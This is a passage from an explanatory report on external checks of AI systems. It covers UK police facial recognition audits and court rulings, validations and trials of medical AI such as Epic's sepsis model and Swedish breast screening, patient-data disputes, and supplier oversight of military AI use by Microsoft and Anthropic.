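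| 1,800 of them, picked as likely to be nearby | 10 | 8.9 | 1.8 | 16% |

On the longest watchlist, half the alerts are wrong, even though the software wrongly flags fewer than 0.02% of innocent passers-by. Shortening the list at random doesn't improve that share, because it reduces correct and false alerts in the same proportion. To improve it, the police have to list people they have reason to expect in that place. An auditor who tests only the software cannot tell how well the police choose.

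The officer's decision is supposed to catch the remaining errors. The Met's system misidentified Shaun Thompson, a community worker against knife crime. According to The Canary, he said he cooperated and showed officers his bank cards and passport, but they still believed the software. His case shows that a human check is weaker if the officer starts by trusting the alert, though it can't show how often this happens.

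### A court ruling and a laboratory test

The first decisive outside check was a lawsuit against South Wales Police by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of the technology had been unlawful. Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy not statute* explains that the judges found the criteria for putting people on watchlists too vague, and that the public could not sufficiently foresee when the police might scan them. The judges also found that the force had not done enough to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's wish to keep details confidential did not excuse the force, because the police were responsible for checking.

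The ruling allowed forces to keep using the technology if they tightened their policies and followed data protection law. For almost six years, no court tested what those conditions required. In April 2026 the High Court decided a case that Thompson brought with Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Page writes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the judges had to decide whether the Met's policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights. They would not accept, "on the thin submissions advanced before us", that concerns about discrimination made the policy unlawful. Tech Policy Press notes that they repeatedly declined to consider hypothetical problems, which the Court of Appeal had been readier to do. The judges ruled on the arguments in front of them, so their decision is not evidence that the software treats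 groups equally.

The NPL tested the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use, and published its results in 2023. The Met says it already knew from American government tests that the algorithm performed well, and wanted to understand how it performed in real police operations. The NPL covered live, retrospective and operator-initiated use. It found that false alerts were spread evenly across demographic groups if the police set the threshold at 0.6 or above. That finding depends on a setting the police control and applies only to the software the NPL tested.

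Essex Police overlooked the second limit. The force promised to use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, but that figure came from a test of NEC's software, and the force had bought Corsight's. Big Brother Watch pointed out the mistake. The same score may not mean the same thing in both companies' software, so the force was citing a sound test of NEC's system as evidence about Corsight's, which nobody had tested in that way.

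### The force that paused

Essex is also the clearest British case of outside research stopping a deployment. In 2025, Cambridge University researchers commissioned by the force asked paid actors to walk past its cameras. At the threshold the police were using, the system recognised only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. It was more likely to recognise men than women, and Black participants than other participants.

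If a Black suspect and a white suspect are equally wanted and both walk past the camera, the police are more likely to catch the Black one. Critics of facial recognition usually fear a different bias, that it will wrongly flag Black people more often, and the researchers saw signs of that too. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes their report as saying that four of six false alerts involved Black people, who made up 23.8% of the sample. If false alerts were random with respect to race, four or more of the six would involve Black people only about 3% of the time. The researchers still called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right for six events.

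Essex Police told Biometric Update that it paused its use of facial recognition because one academic study had raised the possibility of bias, although a second had found no statistically relevant bias. The last deployment on the force's list was on 26 August 2025. The force then worked with the supplier on the software, sought further academic advice and revised its procedures. In March 2026 it said it was confident that it could resume deployments.

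The NPL's new test of Corsight's software came out in the same month. The software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men on the watchlist. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance, but this doesn't show that the two rates are equal. Cambridge had found a difference in the same direction. The results differed far more on the overall share of wanted people the system found, which was 89% in the NPL's test and 51% in Cambridge's. The tests may have used different software versions and conditions, but the gap is large enough that a police force should want a test on its own streets before relying on a laboratory figure.

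In their equality impact assessment, Essex Police (2026) list several outside checks: American government test results that the supplier provided during procurement, an academic review, an algorithm audit by the standards body BSI, and accreditation under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. The study that led to the pause measured how the force's own installation performed. Big Brother Watch say the cameras had scanned 2.5 million people by then.

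The public learned of the pause from the ICO, more than six months after the last deployment. The Met and most other forces have continued to use facial recognition.

### What the ICO's audits cover

The ICO began auditing individual forces nine years after the Met first deployed facial recognition. Its first report, published in August 2025, covered South Wales and Gwent. The ICO (2025) described the series as a way to get "firm assurances" that police use is lawful and properly governed.

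On 20 November 2026 the ICO published its audit of the Met. It rated the force's data protection "reasonable", the second-highest of four grades, and made 29 recommendations. The three urgent ones all concerned searches of stored images. In August the ICO had similarly reported, from five other audits, that forces complied better in live use than in retrospective searches (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). Street cameras attract most of the protests, but a stored-image search can involve people who do not know that the police hold their picture. In December 2025 the Home Office, the interior ministry, disclosed that the algorithm for searching the national police database was in some circumstances more likely to return wrong matches for certain demographic groups.

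In these audits, the ICO examines how a force handles personal data:

- whether senior officers are responsible for the technology and staff have training
- whether the force records what data it uses, where they come from and who receives them
- whether it gets stored images from appropriate sources and deletes them in time
- whether it checks its systems for accuracy and bias.

The ICO checks whether the police have tested the software, but doesn't test it itself. When it audited Essex Police in November 2025, the force had already turned its cameras off because of possible bias, yet the ICO still found a "reasonable" level of assurance for live use. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) acknowledges the pause. The rating is consistent with the pause because a force that notices a risk, reports it to its managers and stops is handling the risk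 properly, but it isn't a judgment of the cameras themselves.

On the day the Met's audit came out, Big Brother Watch (2026) responded to news that 100 Met officers were trying out handheld facial recognition, which the audit had not assessed.

The audits have at least led police forces to agree to changes. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the first five forces accepted, in full or in part, all 107 of the ICO's recommendations. Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the problems were. Computer Weekly criticised the first published report for its lack of detail and noted that the ICO had agreed the scope with the forces beforehand. Tim Morgan, a chief superintendent, welcomed the audit as independent assurance on data protection, and it did provide that. But it supports at most part of his further claim, that oversight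 and scrutiny put the forces in a stronger position to show that their use was "fair, legitimate, ethical and proportionate".

### Whether the cameras are worth using

A system can be accurate and lawful and still achieve nothing. A trial by British Transport Police, who police the railways, scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost about £320,000. The software made one false match, whereas the better of the NPL's two rates for Corsight would imply about nine in a crowd of that size. An auditor checking for false alerts would have been satisfied, but the trial led directly to no arrests.

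From October 2025 to March 2026, more than 470,000 people passed the fixed cameras in the Metropolitan Police's pilot in Croydon, south London. Police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. Those arrested included suspects wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

No accuracy test could have predicted this difference. The NPL measures how often the software recognises a wanted person who walks past. It cannot measure whether wanted people will walk past, whether officers will catch them, or whether officers would have found them without the software. A data protection audit doesn't address those questions either. The answers matter because, in the expected-value model, even a perfect audit can't justify deploying a system that brings no benefit. The Dutch police dropped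 their crime forecasts partly for this reason.

Arrests are an imperfect measure of the benefit of facial recognition. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 stops led to no arrest, though the alerts may all have been correct. The Home Office presents these stops as part of managing offenders, but a critic could see most of them as intrusion with little benefit.

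The Met also reported that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. These figures don't show what would have happened without the cameras. Crime may also have been falling in places that had none, or offenders may have moved to nearby streets. Big Brother Watch cite a Cambridge study that found no noticeable effect on crime in Essex during or after deployments. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at Birmingham, found no clear evidence that earlier police trials had produced operational benefits, according to Solicitor News' *UK government consults on facial recognition legal framework amid privacy concerns*.

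Better evidence would not be hard to collect. A force could list suitable places and dates, randomly choose which ones get cameras, and send the same number of officers to all of them. Comparing arrests with and without cameras would show how many the cameras added. Olken used random assignment in the same way to measure what audits did for Indonesian roads. On 25 November 2026 Parliament's Home Affairs Committee took up the broader question in *New inquiry* (2026), which will examine whether new police technology is delivering its intended benefits.

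### A watchdog without a start date

On 4 November 2026 the government announced a law specifically on police facial recognition and a new independent watchdog. Under the plan, police may use the technology only when they have reason to believe wanted people could be in the area. Independent testers must check it for bias by age, sex and race. The government will also write a code of practice that every force must follow. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies, monitor compliance and enforce standards.

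On the details available so far, the watchdog could stop a deployment only indirectly. In "extreme cases" where a force breaks the rules, it could take enforcement action that might end in a court injunction against using the technology. A judge would make the final decision, and the cameras could keep running until then. Police in the EU, by contrast, need approval from a court or independent authority for each live use. The British watchdog resembles the oversight body in the expected-value model, whose worth depends on how reliably and how early it acts. It would also have more power over unlawful deployments than useless ones, although the rule requiring police to have reason to expect wanted people to be present may prevent some useless deployments.

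The announcement gave no date for the watchdog to begin work. The watchdog depends on the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when William Webster, the existing Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, responded on 17 November. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster supported the plan but asked what meaningful oversight would look like in practice, who would decide whether a technology works and is acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise.

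The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports that in June the Met was preparing to use live facial recognition in the West End and Soho.

### Whether the police should have waited

The police and their supporters argue that live facial recognition catches people they would otherwise have missed. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) credits it with 962 arrests by the Met in the year to September 2025. Waiting for a watchdog with no start date could mean giving up arrests like these for years. The police also say they are already bound by human rights, equality and data protection law, and the Bridges case showed that courts will enforce these laws. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism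 policing, calls the technology a modern successor to fingerprints and DNA, and stresses that an officer makes the final decision.

Civil-liberties groups argue that a good arrest record does not make up for the lack of a law governing live facial recognition. Big Brother Watch objects that Parliament never passed one and that the cameras treat millions of innocent people as suspects. Liberty welcomed the planned law but said safeguards should have been in place before the cameras reached town centres. On this view, even an accurate scan of someone who has done nothing wrong is an intrusion. When the government opened its consultation in December 2025, Carlo of Big Brother Watch said the government should halt police use of the technology until it had the results, instead of funding more of it (Biometric Update, *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*).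 The legal charity JUSTICE (2026) asked only for a pause in the rollout of 40 new vans until the consultation was over.

The government and the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation both find fault with the current rules. The reviewer wrote in *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) that the present legal framework gives neither the police nor the public enough confidence, and the government calls the existing rules a patchwork.

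The benefit lost in a complete halt depends on how many of the 962 arrests officers would have made anyway, which nobody has measured. The police have a weaker case on testing, because Cambridge's researchers needed only actors, cameras and a watchlist to find that the Essex system missed about half the people it was meant to identify, and the force could have arranged this before scanning the public. New uses are also easier to postpone than established ones, because a force that has never had the cameras loses no existing benefit by waiting. The same is true of the Met's handheld devices, which officers began trying out while the watchdog was still a proposal.

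## Outside checks on AI in health care

Hospitals can check AI more thoroughly than police forces can, because they usually learn what was wrong with a patient. They can compare a model's predictions with later diagnoses, or use the software for a random half of their patients and see which half does better. But hospitals also hold records that people share in confidence, and these checks can't show whether anyone had the right to use them.

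### An early warning that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% rise in mortality, so hospitals want software that spots it early. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In an external validation, researchers test a model on patients whose data was not used to develop it, preferably at another hospital. Andrew Wong and colleagues did this for Epic's model at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2021, about three years after the model's release. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from ten months in 2018 and 2019. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, they used official diagnostic criteria to identify 2,552 stays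 with sepsis. They then checked which of those patients the model had flagged.

Epic's sepsis model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It also sent alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Researchers compare such models by a ranking score, calculated like the detection score in the laboratory tests for lies, on which guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

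In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objects that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a high score may come too late to warn anyone. An outside auditor who repeated Epic's test with its definition of sepsis would probably have confirmed its result. The auditor had to question what the developer was measuring, as with the algorithm that predicted cost instead of need.

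Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined the outside tests of several Epic models:

| What the model predicts | Ranking score from Epic | Combined score from outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death, for end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
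| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The gap between Epic's figures and outside results isn't always large, since Epic's figure for deterioration held up. Part of the end-of-life gap may come from the choice of patients, because two of the three outside studies covered only people with cancer. The sepsis result is harder to excuse. Scores at eleven sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Nine of those sites were hospitals in a single network, and their scores spanned the same range as the full group's, so a hospital can learn only a limited amount from a validation at another hospital, even one in the same network.

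### What changed, and what stayed in use

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It predicts sepsis as defined clinically, by organ damage and suspected infection, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. This time the outside results were close to the developer's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and the new one scored higher at every health system.

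| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Thresholds differ between hospitals, which is a practical reason for testing locally. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer if it copied Emory's threshold of 37.

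The last row affects how to interpret the 60% figure. Epic advises against relying on the model in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, Michigan's 60% falls to about 42%. An early warning might not have helped people who were already that ill when they arrived, but a hospital should know that the model doesn't cover them.

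Staff would also have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduced their number, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

A model is also harder to test once it is in use. A doctor who sees an alert may order blood cultures and antibiotics, and Wong and colleagues counted those same orders as evidence of a suspected infection, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely. Running both versions with the alerts hidden from doctors would have avoided this problem, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care. That test would have been easier to run before they did.

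The outside tests probably contributed to the better design, since the second version corrected several faults that researchers had identified. But the old model remained in use after the bad result was published. Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Each of those organisations could have switched the original off, but the study didn't require them to.

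### A randomised trial of breast screening

Even the four-hospital study couldn't show whether the sepsis model saves lives. A good prediction helps only if staff notice it, believe it and do something useful they would not otherwise have done. To find out, researchers have to compare similar patients treated with and without the software.

A Swedish breast screening trial called MASAI randomly assigned women either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each set of X-rays, or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and helped the radiologists with their decisions. The trial therefore tested the software together with the people using it.

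The researchers checked for harm before the trial had finished. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual procedure, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The difference in cancers found narrowly missed statistical significance, so the researchers treated it only as evidence that detection had not fallen.

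Gommers and colleagues published the full results, covering about 106,000 women, in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Doctors diagnosed 12% fewer cancers between screenings in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

A higher detection rate can be misleading because screening may find slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone, and each of these raises the percentage detected. It therefore helps to look at the cancers found between screenings as well. Based on the published percentages, for every 100 cancers in the standard group, 74 were found at screening and 26 afterwards. In an AI group of the same size, about 95 would be found at screening and 23 afterwards. That is roughly 21 more cancers found at screening, but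 only about 3 fewer found before the next appointment. Many of the other 18 may be cancers that a later screening would have caught, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Some may have been harmless. The trial results don't yet show how many were of each kind, or that fewer women die when AI is used.

A randomized trial supports deployment more strongly than an audit of the model would. An auditor estimates how likely the software is to be unacceptable, and the hospital must then guess how much good or harm will follow. A trial directly measures some of that good and harm, compared with what doctors would otherwise have done. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one group was healthier to begin with. The British police have no comparable measurement for their cameras.

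Mammography shows how far the two kinds of evidence can differ. *AI software as a third reader* reports earlier findings that Transpara, the software in the Swedish trial, correctly classified about half of the cancers that appear between screenings. The trial found only 12% fewer such cancers, a difference that may be due to chance, whereas an official who read only the earlier figure might have expected them to fall by half. A radiologist may decide not to call a woman back even when the software marks her image as suspicious.

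*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* has a similar limitation. It tested another system on 115,973 past cases from five screening services. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women where the first human reader had found 7.54, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%. About ten more women per 1,000 would return for further tests to find fewer than two extra cancers. Past images can't show whether a second reader in real screening would reject many of those recalls or trust the software and accept them.

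Trials take years, and suppliers may change the software in the meantime. The Swedish result also applies to a particular way of using the software. The trial would be much weaker evidence for a hospital that let the same software replace a radiologist entirely, or that normally had only one radiologist read each image. Hospitals can't run a trial for every update, so they will still need to validate that a new version performs at least as well as the one in the trial.

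### The Royal Free and DeepMind

Patients can have reason to object to medical AI even if it works perfectly. In July 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began working with DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. They developed Streams, an app for monitoring patients with kidney disease. The trust gave DeepMind access to the records of 1.6 million patients without proper consent, as Kwon recounts in *Google’s DeepMind, UK’s NHS Criticized for Sharing Data*. The public learned of the data sharing in 2016 from *New Scientist* magazine.

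In July 2017 the ICO, the data protection regulator that now audits police facial recognition, ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. It made no finding against DeepMind.

The regulator also required the trust to commission an outside audit. The law firm Linklaters carried it out and concluded in 2018 that the trust was using Streams lawfully. Because a regulator had ordered it, the audit carried more weight than one sought for publicity would have. But it came almost three years after the work began, and a finding that the trust was using the app lawfully in 2018 couldn't make the original transfer lawful.

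DeepMind announced its own panel of independent reviewers when it founded its health division in February 2016. The panel's first annual report listed nine members (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). They were unpaid. DeepMind gave them a budget of £50,000, and they spent £59,315 in the first year, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*.

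The panel reached a milder conclusion than the regulator. It criticised the original agreement for a "lack of clarity" but found no evidence that anyone had breached a contract or data-sharing agreement, ITPro reports in *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*. Both conclusions can be right, because two organisations can keep to an agreement that is itself unlawful. A reader who saw only the panel's finding could easily have missed this possibility.

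The reviewers told DeepMind to hold itself to a higher standard than other organisations, to engage more with the public and to explain how its health division would make money. In a published reply, DeepMind Health (2017) listed the changes it would make. However, the reviewers reportedly had doubts about their access to information, the force of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

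In November 2018 DeepMind announced that its health division would move to Google, which also ended its independent review panel, as Research Professional News reported. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent* quotes the explanation that the panel had been a governance structure for a UK entity, and the division was about to become part of a global one. When the team joined Google, DeepMind said it looked forward to continuing its partnerships with the Royal Free and two other NHS trusts, and the hospital work went on without the panel.

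The panel was a weak check because DeepMind could close it in response to criticism, though nothing here proves that it did. In the earlier example, an oversight body that halted 80% of bad systems made deployment worthwhile without a prior audit, but the benefit disappeared if it halted fewer than two-thirds. If the auditee can dissolve the body, and does so in more than one in six of the cases where the body would have acted, the rate falls below two-thirds and the city should no longer deploy. A reorganisation that dissolves the body at the wrong moment has the same effect as a deliberate attempt to avoid scrutiny. DeepMind's panel was weaker than this body to begin with, because it could only make recommendations and could not halt a system.

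Members may also soften their reports to keep their influence if they know the auditee can end their work, though there is no sign of this in DeepMind's case. The ICO was a stronger check on the same project because it could apply the law and neither DeepMind nor the trust could abolish it.

### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

The NHS faced a similar dispute in 2025 over a much larger set of records. Researchers at University College London and King's College London were training a model called Foresight on data from about 57 million people in England. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares it to auto-complete for medical histories. The model predicts a patient's next medical event from past ones, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions. Its training data included more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023.

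The project had strong technical safeguards. NHS England removed direct identifiers such as names, let only approved researchers see the data, and kept the data and the model inside its own secure system. Amazon and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model.

General practitioners (GPs) had supplied patient data for research on COVID-19, and their representatives objected that they hadn't known anyone was using it to train an AI model. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its own data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. It maintained that patient privacy was central to the project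 and that strict controls kept the data secure. This response addressed the risk of leaks but not the doctors' question of whether patients' data had been used beyond the purpose they had been told about.

Foresight was still paused in the autumn of 2026. Most public information about the aftermath comes from medConfidential, a campaign group that strongly opposes the project. *The Adolescent Health Study*, by medConfidential, says that the ICO investigated and held NHS England responsible for the data, but not Health Data Research UK, even though that institute had arranged the researchers' access. It also says that the ICO accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. The group disputes both points, citing a preprint that the researchers published in August 2026.

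Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. The investigation report does not appear to be public, and the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone asked for it.

An independent group advises NHS England on access to data. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), nobody has submitted Foresight for approval since the pause. Other projects from the same data centre did go to the advisers, and medConfidential says most of them needed improvement. According to medConfidential, the government also issued a new direction in 2026 allowing wider use of the GP data. That may give later projects a firmer legal basis, but it doesn't change what doctors and patients were told when the NHS collected the data.

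The pause is a loss for patients if Foresight would have helped them, but nobody knows whether it would have. The researchers had trained several versions and measured their predictions, but when the work stopped they had not asked to release any results from the secure system. In their preprint, they call for rigorous evaluation in real clinical settings.

### Why data review has to come first

In both the Royal Free and Foresight cases, outsiders objected only after researchers or developers had used the records. NHS England could stop further work on Foresight, but the model had already been trained on the full dataset. Patients can do little to prevent such use because they can't see who has opened their files. This is the main argument for outside oversight wherever the data are sensitive, even if the software makes no decisions about anyone.

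| Worry | Check that addresses it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong about this hospital's patients | Validation on the hospital's own recent patients | Whether using it improves care |
| Patients gain nothing, or come to harm | Randomised trial that measures their health | Whether the result holds for a new version or another way of using it |
| Someone uses records without the right to | Review before access, by a body the auditee can't close | Whether the model works |

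A hospital should review data use first, since it can't undo a disclosure, and then run the model silently before staff come to depend on it. Validation also needs patient records, so an outside check can add to the privacy problem. Wong and colleagues limited this problem by having each of the four health systems analyse its own patients and share only the results. An ethics board at each site approved the study and waived individual consent because the risk was minimal. An outside auditor could similarly send its tests to the hospital instead of asking for patient records.

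## Selling AI to militaries and security agencies

Unlike hospitals, armies and intelligence services rarely tell outsiders, including the company that sold them a system, even what they use it for. Some of the usual checks also don't apply. The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the White House memorandum on high-impact AI excludes national security systems.

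The supplier can still write limits into its contract, but it then has to find out whether the customer follows them. This is difficult because the customer keeps its operations secret, and the supplier has often promised all its customers that it won't read their data.

### Microsoft's two reviews

In early 2025, news reports linked Microsoft's Azure cloud service and AI products to the Israeli military's choice of targets in Gaza. Microsoft hired an outside firm to help with a review, and the reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israel Ministry of Defense had broken the company's terms. It added that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

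A finding like this is only weak evidence that the ministry is keeping to the terms. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 30% chance the ministry was breaking them. Reviewers who can't see a customer's data might find nothing in 80% of cases where the customer breaks the terms, and in 95% of cases where it doesn't. Finding nothing would then lower the chance only from 30% to about 27%.

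On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure since 2022. According to The Decoder's summary of the allegations, *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), the system recorded millions of calls a day, and intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. Leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it may not all have belonged to the unit.

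Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the storage and AI services that a unit of the ministry used.

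The second review also relied on Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal documents. The main difference seems to be that the reviewers now knew what to look for. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access. Without that information, Microsoft would have had to work from clues such as the volume of storage. If a minute of recorded speech takes up about one megabyte, 11,500 terabytes would hold roughly 190 million hours of calls, but the same space could equally hold video or backups.

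Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in 2026, reports that Covington's factual findings had not changed. It also announces five reforms:

- stricter review of national security deals before signing
- closer control over how staff in some countries handle government security clearances
- regular reviews of its policies on acceptable use as circumstances change
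- more guidance for employees on what those policies forbid
- a channel through which employees can raise concerns, anonymously if they wish.

The last two of the five make it more likely that the next warning will come from inside the company, but none of them lets Microsoft or anyone else see what a customer does with the technology.

### Why nobody opened the files

Neither Microsoft nor Covington looked at the ministry's data. Microsoft explains that it treats privacy as a fundamental right and that customers have to be able to trust its services. This is a serious argument, because a company that opened one government's files after a newspaper report would struggle to convince a hospital that it would never open the hospital's files.

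The Decoder objects that the review therefore did not answer the central questions of what data the military stored and how it used that data. It also notes that the summary omits the departure of Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli office was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. If local staff knew more than they passed on, customer privacy explains only some of the gaps in what headquarters knew.

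Covington was independent of the ministry, but Microsoft chose the firm and wrote the public summary, so the firm was not independent of Microsoft. This arrangement would probably score 2 out of 3 for independence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the same as a New York hiring audit by an outside firm.

Microsoft acted without reading the data. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, which put the burden of proof on the ministry. A contract could go further and name an inspector with a security clearance whom both sides accept. The inspector would examine the data and tell the supplier only whether the customer had kept to the terms. The privacy objection would be much weaker because the customer would have agreed to this before storing any data.

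The withdrawal may have changed little for the people whose calls the unit recorded. The Guardian later reported that the data appeared to have left the country after its first article, and its sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also mentions reports that the ministry planned to use a competitor. The unit had seven weeks to prepare between the first article and Microsoft's announcement.

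The move may even have reduced outside scrutiny. According to The Decoder, Amazon and Google agreed to build data centres in Israel under a government programme called Nimbus, partly to keep official data out of reach of foreign regulators. Data stored in the Netherlands did not have this protection.

### Limits agreed before the sale

Microsoft relied on terms that apply to all its customers, whereas Anthropic agreed specific limits with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and that the Pentagon began using a version for national security work in March 2025. The terms for that version allowed some uses that Anthropic's ordinary terms did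 not, including certain intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had less power to enforce its terms than Microsoft did:

| | Microsoft and the Israeli ministry | Anthropic and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden use | Mass surveillance of civilians | Mass surveillance of Americans, lethal autonomous warfare |
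| What the supplier could see | Bills, storage volumes, services used, its own staff's messages | Neither the prompts nor, directly, how the Pentagon used the model |
| Why it couldn't see more | Its privacy commitments | The way the Pentagon's systems were set up |
| Could it switch the system off? | Yes, and it switched off part of it | No |

The court described Anthropic's limits as purely contractual. Once the Pentagon has a model on its systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The government version records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. These scores might reveal misuse, and an inspector with the right clearance could in principle check them without showing Anthropic anything secret.

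A supplier can also keep control by reviewing each request before it helps. Microsoft did this in the weeks after the attacks of 7 October 2023, when it gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. This arrangement suits a short emergency better than an army's everyday work, and the Pentagon strongly objected to anything like it.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

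In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his staff to put a similar clause in every AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon objected mainly to giving a supplier a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to the limits at a meeting in December 2025, but that the Pentagon would have had to phone the company for permission when it needed one. A commander in the middle of an operation has good reason not to want to depend on that call.

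The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a US radio station. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

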